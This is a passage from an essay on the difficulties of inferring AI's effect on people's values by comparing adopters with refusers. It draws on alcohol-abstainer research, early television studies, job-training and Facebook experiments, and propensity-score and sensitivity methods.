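The argument applies to one value at a time, and some values may have little to do with refusal. If Kero and colleagues are right that users and non-users differed little on self-direction in 2023, selection at the time of adoption would be hard to use as an explanation for a large gap in self-direction among similar Germans today. The gap could still exist because later adopters were different, or because the groups changed differently for other reasons.

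A value that doesn't itself affect adoption can still differ between adopters and non-adopters, because neighboring values on Schwartz's circle tend to be positively correlated. Suppose only conformity affects adoption, non-adopters score 0.5 standard deviations higher on it than adopters, and conformity correlates at 0.5 with tradition. Non-adopters will then score 0.25 standard deviations higher on tradition too. Values that correlate weakly with whatever drives refusal are safer to compare, but these may differ between a climate activist and a pastor, who may refuse AI for different reasons.

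Knowing the direction of selection can also help when its size is unknown. Early ChatGPT users cared more about stimulation than non-users did. If researchers now found that the same early users cared less about it than comparable non-users, selection on that value could not explain the result, since it would have pushed the gap the other way. That would rule out the most obvious alternative to an effect of AI, though AI still might not be the cause. A finding that early users care more about stimulation deserves much less confidence as evidence of such an effect, because selection could also produce it.

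Even if people who avoid AI held different values from users at the start, researchers may still be able to compare how much each group's values changed. In the Dutch panel that compared generations, this approach would have worked for hedonism but failed for stimulation, so researchers have to justify it separately for each value, using surveys from before AI assistants appeared.

### When "fatal" is the right word

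Comparing adopters with refusers can't give a reliable estimate of AI's effect on a value when three conditions hold. The value influences adoption strongly enough to create a gap at least as large as the effect, the gap lasts, and researchers have neither an accurate measurement from before adoption nor good reason to think both groups would have changed alike without AI. A single survey in 2026 that compared adopters with principled refusers on universalism or tradition would probably meet all three conditions. Researchers could report the gap but would have no basis for attributing any particular share of it to AI.

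When people refuse AI because of the values being measured, comparing them with users fails, even with excellent earlier measurements, if everyone without the conviction behind the refusal has adopted AI. It also fails if people adopted AI because their values had begun to change and researchers hadn't detected the change in surveys. In either case, researchers would need people whose use of AI depended on something other than their values, such as an employer's decision or a coin toss.

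## What earlier studies of abstainers found about their own comparison groups

Alcohol researchers have compared drinkers with non-drinkers for decades, and in the 1950s psychologists compared children who had television at home with children who didn't. In both fields, researchers who looked closely at the abstainers found that they often differed from users for reasons unrelated to alcohol or television. The alcohol studies have far more data, but the television studies are closer to the question about AI because some of them measured values.

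### Drinkers who quit because they were ill

Many studies have found that people who have a drink or two a day die at a lower rate than people who don't drink. Researchers express this as a relative risk, the death rate among drinkers divided by the rate among abstainers. *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) pooled 107 studies with more than 4.8 million participants. Low-volume drinkers, who had between about one drink a week and two a day, had a relative risk of 0.85, so their death rate was 15% lower than that of abstainers.

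In many of these studies, the abstainers included "sick quitters", people who had stopped drinking because of poor health. If a man gives up wine after a heart attack and dies two years later, such a study counts him as an abstainer who died, which makes abstinence look riskier. In 86 of the 107 studies, the abstainers included former drinkers, people who had less than one drink a week, or both.

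A rough calculation shows how much former drinkers could distort comparisons between drinkers and non-drinkers. Zhao and colleagues found that former drinkers' death rate was 1.22 times that of abstainers. In *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data*, Srivatsa, Farkouh and colleagues (2026) studied 6,755 Americans aged 45 to 84, and 54% of the non-drinkers had once drunk. If low-volume drinking had no effect on health and former drinkers died at 1.22 times the rate of everyone else, the non-drinkers' average rate would be 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 1.22 = 1.12 times the drinkers' rate. The drinkers' relative risk would then be 1 / 1.12 = 0.89, so counting former drinkers as non-drinkers would be enough to make low-volume drinking appear to prevent 11% of deaths.

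An earlier review of 87 studies, by Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Moderate" Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk?*, found a relative risk of 0.86 for low-volume drinkers. It rose to 0.97 after the researchers adjusted for who counted as an abstainer and for other features of the studies. Before adjustment, people who had less than one drink a week seemed to benefit just as much as low-volume drinkers, with a relative risk of 0.84. So little alcohol is unlikely to prolong anyone's life, so the abstainers were probably less healthy to begin with. (The evidence from this check was weaker in the 2023 review, where the figure for these occasional drinkers was 0.92.)

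Researchers studying AI could run the same check by comparing people who have never used a chatbot with daily users and with people who use one twice a year. If the twice-a-year users differ from the never-users almost as much as the daily users do, AI is probably not the main reason for the differences.

In *Why Do Only Some Cohort Studies Find Health Benefits From Low-Volume Alcohol*, Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2024) separately pooled the better of the 107 studies. They preferred studies that kept former and occasional drinkers out of the abstainer group, and studies that recruited people at a typical age of 55 or younger and followed them into later life. Age at recruitment matters because more people in poor health stop drinking as they get older, which makes the remaining drinkers look healthier and the abstainers look sicker. The intervals in the table show the range of values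 reasonably compatible with the data.

| Studies pooled | Number | Relative risk for low-volume drinkers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with results for these drinkers | 99 | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Older participants, mixed abstainer group | 18 | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.89 |
| Younger participants | 51 | 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| No former or occasional drinkers among abstainers | 18 | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
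| Younger participants and no former or occasional drinkers among abstainers | 6 | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.11 |

Correcting the abstainer group alone did not remove the apparent benefit, since the relative risk was still 0.88. The apparent benefit almost disappeared only in the six studies that met both conditions, and their results are still compatible with a benefit of about 10%.

### Lifetime abstainers are unusual too

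If former drinkers explained the whole benefit, it should disappear when researchers compare drinkers with people who have never drunk. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) pooled eight recent studies that made this comparison and still found a relative risk of 0.84 for moderate drinkers. It rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate but noted some concerns about bias in all eight studies.

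Moderate drinking may protect people a little, or lifetime abstainers may be less healthy for other reasons. In the study by Srivatsa and colleagues, 77% of lifetime abstainers were women, compared with 58% of occasional drinkers, and abstainers had less income and education than current drinkers. Some of the people classed as lifetime abstainers had probably drunk in the past. The researchers cite earlier studies in which 33% to 67% of people who said they had never drunk were former drinkers.

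Srivatsa and colleagues also tested how much the choice of comparison group matters. Moderate drinkers had heart attacks at 0.57 times the rate of all non-drinkers and 0.53 times the rate of lifetime abstainers, so removing former drinkers didn't weaken the apparent benefit. The ratio rose to 0.78 when the researchers used occasional drinkers as the comparison group. It fell to 0.64 when they also classified former drinkers by how much they used to drink, and this estimate was compatible with no benefit. Only about 8% of participants were moderate drinkers, so some of the variation may be chance.

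Researchers also disagree about whether to control for smoking. Studies that controlled for it found a larger benefit from low-volume drinking than studies that didn't. If smokers are just more likely to drink, controlling for smoking is right. But Stockwell and colleagues suggest that drinking may lead some people to smoke, in which case controlling for smoking hides part of the harm. Researchers face the same problem if they control for religiosity measured after years of AI use, because the AI use may have changed it.

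Srivatsa and colleagues report that genetic studies, which use inherited differences that affect how much people drink, have found no benefit or some harm from drinking. Selection is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the apparent benefit, but the dispute continues. HealthDay's *How Much Alcohol Is Actually Safe?* (2026) describes two sets of research that the US government commissioned for its new dietary guidelines. One found no protective effect at any level of drinking, and the other linked moderate drinking to a lower risk of early death. The first shares an author, Timothy Naimi, with the reviews by Stockwell and Zhao, so it is not fully independent of them.

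### People who tried AI and quit

Quitters and never-users can differ from users in opposite directions. *Identifying drinking patterns in a middle-aged population*, a Danish study, estimated that, compared with low-level drinkers, the death rate was 13% lower among women who had never drunk and 17% higher among women who currently abstained. Both estimates are uncertain, but a researcher who pooled the two groups might conclude that abstainers died at about the same rate as low-level drinkers.

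Surveys such as Pew's in 2026 pool people who have quit AI with people who never used it. Excluding the quitters can also bias the result, because some may have quit over the effect that researchers want to measure. Suppose 1,000 people start using AI, 400 never do, and both groups would average 4.0 for tradition without it. AI permanently lowers the scores of 200 users by 0.5 points each, so its average effect on everyone who started is −0.10. If 100 of those 200 then quit because their families complain about the change, excluding them shrinks the measured effect to about −0.06.

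| How researchers classify the 100 quitters | Adopters' average | Non-adopters' average | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As non-adopters | 3.94 | 3.90 | +0.04 |
| Left out | 3.94 | 4.00 | −0.06 |
| As adopters | 3.90 | 4.00 | −0.10 |

The usual survey definition makes AI seem to strengthen concern for tradition. Leaving out the quitters gets the direction right but captures only about half the effect. Counting them as adopters is the only approach that gives the right answer, because the two groups would have had the same average without AI. With real people, researchers would still have to deal with selection into trying AI.

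Surveys should therefore ask non-users whether they have ever used AI, how much, when they stopped and why. Researchers can then compare everyone who started with people who never did, and report the quitters separately. Some answers will be wrong, as in alcohol surveys, because people forget trying a chatbot or don't realize that a tool they used was AI.

### English children before and after television

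In 1955, fewer than half of British people watched television regularly. For *Television and the Child* (1958), Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince tested 4,500 children aged 10–11 or 13–14 in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They matched children who had a set at home with children who didn't by sex, age, intelligence and social class, and chose both from the same classroom where possible. They excluded children who regularly watched at other people's homes. This left 1,854 children.

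Viewers went to Sunday school less often than the children they were matched with. The researchers had also tested about 2,200 children in Norwich shortly before a new transmitter opened, when hardly any family there had a set. A year later they compared 370 of these children, some whose families had since bought a set and similar children whose families hadn't. The future viewers had gone to Sunday school less often even before they had television. Families who bought a set early were less religious, and matching on four characteristics had not removed that difference. Without the earlier test, the gap in attendance could have been mistaken for an effect of television, such as keeping children at home or making them materialistic.

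The Norwich study also found a selection bias that could hide an effect. Children who later got a television already read more comics than the other children. After they had watched for a while, they read about as many as the others. A survey taken only at that point would have suggested that television had no effect on comic reading, even though viewing had apparently reduced it.

Himmelweit and colleagues found small differences in values and outlook that they attributed to television. Viewers wished for more ambitious jobs than non-viewers, had more "middle-class" ideas of what makes a job good, and more often thought that success required self-confidence. However, the two groups expected to get almost the same jobs. The effects were strongest among less academic 13- and 14-year-olds, and television had little influence on subjects that children could learn about from parents and friends.

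The content of the programs makes this explanation more believable. The television plays the researchers sampled mostly showed upper-middle-class city life, made manual work look dull and rewarded self-confidence. Viewers' values differed from the other children's in the same direction. However, ambitious families may have been quicker to buy a set. The researchers say that the differences in outlook didn't exist before television arrived, but a simple comparison of two groups of 185 children can reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a small initial difference. The Norwich study is therefore better evidence that television didn't cause the gap in Sunday school attendance than that it caused the differences in values.

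### Towns that television hadn't reached

The comparison in England was possible only for a few years. For *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (1961), Schramm, Lyle and Parker could not find a suitable American town where few or no children had been exposed to television. They went to Canada instead and compared two communities in the same region, one with plenty of television and one that had none yet.

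The selection that biased the comparison of Sunday school attendance is much weaker when towns are compared instead of families, unless the towns themselves differ. A family without a set in a town with good reception may have rejected television or been unable to afford it. In a town with no signal, even the families who would have been keenest to buy a set don't have one.

The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues improved on this design in *The Impact of Television* (1986). They studied a Canadian town they called Notel, which had no television reception because it lay in a valley. They tested its residents in 1973, shortly before television arrived, and again two years later. They also studied two similar towns that already had television, one with a single channel and one with several. After television came to Notel, its children became more aggressive in the playground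 and held more stereotyped views of what suits boys and girls.

Those views about gender are closer to values than most outcomes in this research. The residents of Notel had not chosen to go without television, and the earlier measurements showed how the town differed from the others at the start. But the arrival of television in one town is only one case, as is a single Hasidic dynasty's ban on AI. A study of this kind on AI would be more convincing than a comparison with people who refuse to use AI, particularly if the study covered dozens of towns.

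### Non-viewers who didn't fit the theory

By the 1970s nearly every American home had a television, and researchers mostly compared people who watched a lot with people who watched a little. George Gerbner and his colleagues argued that heavy viewing "cultivates" a worldview that resembles television drama, with more danger and less reason to trust people. In surveys, heavy viewers tended to be more fearful and mistrustful than light viewers.

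In *The "Scary World" of the Nonviewer and Other Anomalies* (1980), the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalyzed national survey data that Gerbner's team had used, separating people who watched no television from light viewers. On many questions, the nonviewers were more fearful or alienated than the light viewers, although they should have been the least affected if television caused fear and mistrust. Hirsch also found that the link between viewing and these attitudes became much weaker when he controlled for several background characteristics at once.

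Gerbner's team replied that non-viewers were a very small and unusual group, and therefore a poor test of the theory. That defense is reasonable, but it also means that non-viewers' answers can't support the theory. Hirsch's results showed that non-viewers couldn't serve as a simple zero point for measuring television's effect, though they didn't show that television had no effect.

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues refined the theory the same year in *Violence Profile No. 11* (1980). They proposed "mainstreaming", in which television draws different groups toward a shared outlook. Non-white Americans were more mistrustful than white Americans overall, but heavier viewing was associated with less mistrust among non-white people and more among white people. They also proposed "resonance", in which television has more influence on people whose own experience matches what they see on it, such as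 residents of high-crime areas.

These refinements make the theory harder to test, since almost any pattern might fit one of them unless researchers predict which groups will change and how. Mainstreaming still raises the useful question of whether AI narrows the gaps between groups. A study that looked only at the overall average could miss this. If AI moved one group's score from 3.0 to 3.2 and an equally large group's from 4.0 to 3.8, the average would stay at 3.5 while the gap fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

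For *Living Without the Screen* (2009), the communication researcher Marina Krcmar interviewed American households that lived without television. Some objected to sex, violence or advertising, while others disliked how much time television took or distrusted the industry behind it. They included religious conservatives and left-wing people with countercultural views. Averaging their values would hide these differences, and pooling people who refuse AI for different reasons would raise the same problem.

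### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Alcohol researchers often treat occasional drinkers as almost unexposed, because less than one drink a week probably has little effect on the body. Occasional AI users are a less certain baseline. In the Hong Kong experiment, five-minute conversations with a persuasive chatbot appeared to change moral judgments for at least two weeks. Ordinary conversations may have much less effect, but researchers would need to show that before treating people who rarely use AI as unexposed.

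The direction of the bias from quitters is also harder to predict for AI than for alcohol. People who stop drinking tend to be less healthy, so counting them as abstainers usually makes drinking look better. People may quit AI because they changed jobs, got bored, disliked its answers or came to think it was wrong. Depending on their reasons, counting them as abstainers could raise or lower the group's average for tradition or self-direction.

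*Television and the Child* could predict how viewers' values might change because the children all watched the same channel and the researchers could analyze its programs. A chatbot gives different answers to different users, and companies replace their models every few months. Researchers could still analyze sampled conversations, but they would need to take new samples repeatedly and from different kinds of users.

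Places without AI assistants are also harder to find than places without television were. Television spread as companies and governments built transmitters, and mountains left some towns without a signal for years. AI assistants came to phones and computers that people already owned. A place without them today may lack internet access or have a government that blocks them. Poverty and censorship could both affect people's values in ways that living behind a mountain probably doesn't.

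## Matching and reweighting non-adopters to resemble adopters

Researchers who can't find a town without AI can still survey adopters and non-adopters in the same country. Most of the non-adopters will be older or less educated than the adopters, but some will be similar in age and education. Researchers can compare adopters with only these similar non-adopters (matching), or keep all the non-adopters and give the similar ones' answers more weight (reweighting). Both methods are meant to estimate the average survey score adopters would have had without AI.

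Himmelweit and colleagues matched children with and without television on four characteristics. Matching on more characteristics is harder because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and a survey of 5,000 people would have few or no non-adopters in most of them. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved that adjusting for a single number, the propensity score, removes the bias from all the characteristics used to calculate it. Here, the propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics adopts AI.

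### From a survey to an estimate

Researchers start with a statistical model, usually a logistic regression, that estimates each person's probability of using AI from age, education, religiosity and other traits. This probability is the person's score, e. A religious 30-year-old electrician and a secular 60-year-old accountant might both score 0.5, but among all the people with that score, adopters and non-adopters should have about the same mix of ages, jobs and beliefs.

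Researchers then pair each adopter with a non-adopter who has a similar propensity score and discard the unmatched non-adopters, or they keep everyone and weight the non-adopters to resemble the adopters. Rubin (2001) used propensity scores and a national medical survey of nearly 30,000 adults to assemble groups of people who had never smoked. A study of AI could assemble a group of never-users in the same way.

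Researchers then check balance, meaning whether the two groups now have, for example, a similar average age and share of graduates. If they don't, researchers change the model and check again. It is best to finish this step before looking at anyone's current values, so that the results can't influence the choice of model. A common rule accepts differences of up to 0.1 standard deviations. That is too lax for values measured before AI use, because an initial gap of that size would mostly persist and could be as large as the effect of AI.

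### How a few people can decide the result

Take 100 people with a propensity score of 0.8. About 80 of them adopt AI and 20 don't, so each non-adopter has to stand in for four adopters. To estimate the effect on adopters, each adopter counts once and each non-adopter counts this many times:

weight = e / (1 − e)

A non-adopter with a 20% chance of adopting gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1. At 95% the weight is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and at 99% it is 99.

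Large weights make the comparison less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. An earlier formula dealt with people who resemble each other because they share a community. For unequal weights, the formula is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose a survey includes 625 adopters and 1,000 non-adopters. Of the non-adopters, 980 have a propensity score of 0.2 and count 0.25 times each, while 20 have a propensity score of 0.95 and count 19 times each. The weights add up to 625, and the effective sample size is 625² / (980 × 0.25² + 20 × 19²), or about 54. The 20 people with high propensity scores account for 61% of the total weight. If five of them refuse AI to protect the climate and score one point higher on universalism than everyone else, they raise the comparison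 group's average universalism score by 5 × 19 / 625 = 0.15 points.

Weighting gives the most influence to non-adopters whose age, education and job make them likely to use AI. These people probably have unusual reasons for not using it, and a larger sample alone would not solve the problem because those reasons are the most likely to be connected with their values.

If non-users were reweighted to match users on age alone, each non-user under 30 in Pew's 2026 survey would count 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.9 times and each one aged 65 or over 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.3 times. The survey's roughly 250 young non-users would then outweigh its roughly 1,000 older ones. In the Italian survey, each non-user aged 18 to 34 would have to represent 11 users on average.

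### Two assumptions

Matching and weighting both assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among people with the same measured characteristics, adopters and non-adopters would have had the same average values without AI. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call this assumption unconfoundedness and stress that researchers cannot test it directly.

The methods also require overlap, which means that no kind of adopter has a propensity score of 1. Researchers can check this by plotting the scores of both groups, and they usually drop adopters who have no counterparts. Imbens and Xu describe a rule that keeps only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the largest weight to 9.

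Dropping adopters also limits the result to those who might plausibly not have adopted AI. If every software engineer under 30 uses AI, a study that drops them can't estimate how AI has affected them, and they may be the people it has affected most.

### Balanced on age and religion, but not on values

An invented survey of 1,000 adopters and 1,000 non-adopters shows how weighting can make non-adopters match adopters on every measured characteristic and still give the wrong answer. The last two columns give average scores for tradition.

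| Group | Adopters | Non-adopters | Weight per non-adopter | Adopters' tradition | Non-adopters' tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, not religious | 500 | 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Under 45, religious | 200 | 100 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 45 and over, not religious | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 45 and over, religious | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Before weighting, 70% of adopters are under 45 and 30% are religious. Among non-adopters, 20% are under 45 and 50% are religious. Adopters average 3.42 on tradition and non-adopters 4.02, a gap of −0.60. After weighting, the non-adopters are also 70% under 45 and 30% religious. Their average falls to 3.62, and the gap shrinks to −0.20.

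Suppose AI has had no effect on anyone, and that in each of the four groups, the people who went on to avoid AI already cared 0.2 points more about tradition. Weighting has then removed the 0.40 points that came from age and religiosity but left the 0.20 that came from existing values, and the balance check would still look perfect. The table would look the same if adopters and avoiders in each group had started out equal and AI had lowered adopters' scores by 0.2.

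Only data from before AI use could separate these explanations. If the researchers had tradition scores from 2021, they could add them to the propensity score and remove most of the remaining gap, though measurement error in the questionnaires would leave some of it.

### Entropy balancing and doubly robust estimates

Finding a propensity model that balances the groups can take several attempts. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, proposed a more direct method. Researchers list the conditions they want, such as equal average age and an equal share of religious people, and an algorithm finds weights that meet those conditions while keeping the weights as even as possible. The method balances only the listed characteristics. In the invented survey, it would have left the same gap of −0.20.

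Doubly robust methods combine weights with a second model, which uses non-adopters' characteristics to predict their values. Researchers use that model to predict what adopters would have scored without AI, then correct the average prediction by the model's average error among the weighted non-adopters. If the model predicts an average tradition score of 3.70 for adopters, but the weighted non-adopters score an average of 0.08 lower than it predicts for them, the corrected estimate is 3.62.

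The estimate is approximately right in large samples if either of the two models is right. But this protects only against errors in how the models use the measured characteristics. If both models leave out people's earlier values, the estimate is still −0.20.

### Trying to reproduce an experiment

Researchers can test these methods by taking a randomized experiment, replacing its control group with people from an ordinary survey, and checking whether adjustment reproduces the experimental result. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training program for people who had great difficulty finding work. The program's men were former addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. In the experiment, training raised the men's 1978 earnings by $886.

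LaLonde then compared the trained men with men from two national surveys. Imbens and Xu reproduce the estimates:

| Adjusted for | Income survey (2,490 men) | Employment survey (15,922 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| All measured characteristics, including earnings in 1975 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The demographic adjustment removed a little under half of the error. Adjusting for everything LaLonde had measured, including earlier earnings, removed more than four-fifths of it, but the training still seemed to have lowered the men's earnings. The groups were very different to begin with, as the men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two surveys.

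Dehejia and Wahba (1999) tried again with propensity scores in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They used the 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were also known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Comparing these men only with similar men from the surveys gave an estimate close to that figure. Keeping just one man per trainee, 185 of the 15,922 in the employment survey, would raise the standard error by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limits precision.

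Smith and Todd objected in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* that the results were highly sensitive to which men and which characteristics the analysis included. Dehejia (2004) replied in *Practical propensity score matching* that researchers need a separate propensity model for each comparison group and should always check whether small changes to that model alter the result. This is good advice, but it won't help researchers determine which result is right when the results differ and there is no experiment to check them against.

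Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data with ten methods, including entropy balancing and doubly robust estimation. With the employment survey, several estimates came close to $1,794. With the income survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they restricted the income-survey comparison to men with good overlap, the estimates were closer together. But all of them were negative, while the experimental effect for the same kind of men was $306, though the sample was small enough for chance to explain the difference. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since the same information may be missing from all of them.

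They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. Training that began after 1975 can't have changed earnings in 1975, so an adequate adjustment should find no effect on them, but every method found a large negative one. The close match with the employment survey was therefore probably partly luck, and researchers without the experiment would have had good reason to doubt the estimates.

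A study of AI could run the same test on values from before chatbots existed. If researchers adjust for everything except people's values in 2021, and AI use in 2026 is still associated with those values, adjusting for the other characteristics hasn't removed the selection bias. Passing the test is less conclusive, because the groups might have diverged after 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Effects on subgroups are even harder to recover than average effects. In the experiment, estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the employment survey as the comparison group, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the average was about right. A claim that AI changes religious users' values more than secular users' values would therefore need stronger evidence than a claim about the average user.

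### Facebook advertising and link sharing

Job training in the 1970s is a distant parallel to AI use. Exposure to digital content, which depends partly on people's own behavior, is a closer one, and Facebook has run many experiments on it.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analyzed 663 advertising experiments. In each, Facebook randomly kept some users from seeing an advertiser's campaign, which gave the true effect. The researchers then set those users aside and tried to estimate the effect from the rest, by comparing people who had seen the ads with people who could have seen them but hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, such as age, interests, activity on Facebook and earlier dealings with the advertiser. The table shows how much the ads appeared to raise each outcome in the median case.

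| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity score | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Double machine learning, a doubly robust method that uses flexible prediction models, did better than propensity scores alone and usually better than no adjustment, but its median estimate for final steps was still almost five times the experimental figure. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) had reached a similar conclusion from 15 campaigns. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

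Selection bias may be harder to correct in advertising than in AI use, because Facebook deliberately shows ads to people who seem likely to buy, whereas chatbots aren't targeted at people whose values are about to change. But a typical survey records perhaps a dozen characteristics rather than 5,000. Gordon and colleagues also found larger errors in campaigns where a larger share of users had seen the ads, probably because fewer unexposed people were left for comparison. As AI spreads, studies of adopters will likewise have fewer non-adopters to compare them with.

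*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. The study measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Facebook had randomly hidden some of these posts, and the experiment showed that seeing one made people 6.8 times as likely to share the link. Eckles and Bakshy then tried to reproduce this estimate using a comparison group of people who had missed the post for ordinary reasons.

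| Adjusted for | Times as likely to share | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
| Age, gender and earlier sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of these, and earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | Under 10% |

Adjusting for one well-chosen fact about people's past behavior removed far more bias than adjusting for a long list of general characteristics. The last estimate does not differ significantly from the experimental one.

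In a study of AI and values, the equivalent of earlier sharing from the same website is an earlier score on the same value, which would probably matter more than everything else in a typical survey. However, the method worked badly for websites that few people had shared from before the study, because earlier sharing then provided little information about anyone's interests. Similarly, researchers can look up old scores for tradition or self-direction, but not for new attitudes, such as whether AI systems deserve moral concern.

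Researchers could test their choice of characteristics directly with experiments like the two that Eckles and Bakshy describe, in which some students chose between mathematics and vocabulary training and others were assigned one at random. The experimenters concluded that the choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of method. Eckles and Bakshy point out that the experiments, with 445 and 202 participants, were too small to show that there had been any bias to remove.

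A larger version could let half of its participants choose whether to use a chatbot for a month and randomly assign the other half to use one or not. If adjustment made the result from the participants who chose match the result from those who were assigned, researchers would have some reason to trust the same adjustment in a survey. The test would still miss confounding that builds up over years.

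### What to adjust for

The most important variables to match or weight on are values measured before AI use, preferably all ten. Age, education and religiosity also belong in the model, as do the other characteristics that Angrisani and colleagues linked to AI use, such as openness to experience and internet skills, if they were measured early enough.

Earlier technology use is a useful variable to add when matching or reweighting. Early mobile-phone users in Schwartz's Italian sample had distinctive values, so the year a person got their first smartphone may partly reflect a taste for novelty that the survey didn't measure. It can't replace an earlier values questionnaire, because people also buy phones for work or because they have the money.

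Researchers should not adjust for current religiosity, political views, trust in institutions, loneliness or attitudes toward AI, because AI use may have changed them. Suppose AI use lowers concern for tradition by 0.10 points, 0.06 of which comes from making users less religious. Comparing adopters and non-adopters who are equally religious in 2026 would remove that 0.06 and leave an apparent effect of 0.04.

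The comparison could also add new bias. If AI makes people less religious, an adopter who is still devout after four years of use was probably more devout at the start than a non-adopter equally devout today. The two would differ in ways that can't be seen in their matching answers.

If nobody surveyed adopters and non-adopters before the adopters started using AI, researchers can ask both groups about facts that AI can't have changed, such as year of birth, schooling completed before 2022 and the religion of their childhood home. Asking people in 2026 how much they valued tradition in 2021 is riskier, since their current values may affect what they remember.

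Some good predictors of AI use should be left out of the model. For example, an employer's decision to pay for a chatbot may have a large effect on an employee's AI use but little connection with the employee's values. Including it would push adopters' and non-adopters' scores further apart and produce larger weights without removing any bias. It would also make the comparison depend more on differences in AI use that come from people's own preferences.

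### Which non-adopters overlap with adopters

Non-adopters who are uninterested in AI overlap most with adopters, since many are similar to them in age, education and belief. The most useful of these non-adopters are probably those whose work gives them little reason to use a chatbot, provided that researchers can find adopters in similar jobs.

Excluded non-adopters overlap mainly with older and poorer adopters. A large survey would include enough older users to match them quite well with older non-users. Most of the matched non-users would be online but not know how to use AI. People who have no internet access or are too ill to use a computer have no counterparts among adopters. In a study of young adopters, almost all excluded non-adopters would get weights close to zero.

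Almost no adopters resemble members of communities that ban AI, but this can be missed if the propensity model leaves out family size, schooling and religious practice. A 25-year-old Hasid can then look like a good match for a secular adopter of the same age in the same city and receive a large weight.

Matching is most misleading for people who refuse AI on principle. Many may have the same age, education and income as adopters, so a plot of propensity scores can show excellent overlap. But the plot doesn't reflect the conviction that keeps them from using AI unless the survey measured it beforehand.

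## Sensitivity analysis and bounds

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured difference between AI users and avoiders would have to be to explain the gap that remains after matching. One such difference might be a conviction that no survey recorded, which researchers therefore can't match on. If only an implausibly strong difference could explain the gap, an effect of AI becomes more believable. An early version of this method helped settle whether smoking causes lung cancer.

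### Hidden differences within matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method starts with matched pairs of one adopter and one non-adopter. If matching has removed all selection bias, either member of a pair was equally likely to be the adopter. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) measures how unequal their chances might really have been. A person with probability p of adopting has odds of p / (1 − p), and Γ limits the ratio between the odds of the two people in each pair:

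1/Γ ≤ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] ≤ Γ

Γ is the largest factor by which hidden bias could make the odds of adopting AI differ between two matched people. If one of them adopted AI and the other didn't, Γ = 1 means each had a 50% chance of being the adopter. At Γ = 1.5, one of them could have had a chance as high as 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. Researchers raise Γ until chance and hidden bias together could have produced the result.

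Suppose the adopter cares less about tradition than the non-adopter in 556 of 1,000 pairs, which is roughly what a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would produce. If AI had no effect and there were no hidden bias, the expected number would be 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. At Γ = 1.1, hidden bias could raise the expected number to 524, and 556 would be barely statistically significant. At Γ = 1.25, hidden bias alone could account for all 556.

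That result is fragile. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) studied whether repeating a school grade in Chile makes pupils less likely to repeat another, and its finding held up to a Γ of 1.34, while a well-known study of smoking held up to about 6. If the odds of adopting AI fell as steeply with moral objections as AI use did in the grading task (by 42% per standard deviation), the odds for two people one standard deviation apart would differ by a factor of 1 / 0.58 = 1.7, which is a Γ of 1.7. That is well above 1.1, but Γ describes the worst case, in which the hidden trait also predicts almost perfectly who cares more about tradition, and moral objections to AI probably don't predict that so well.

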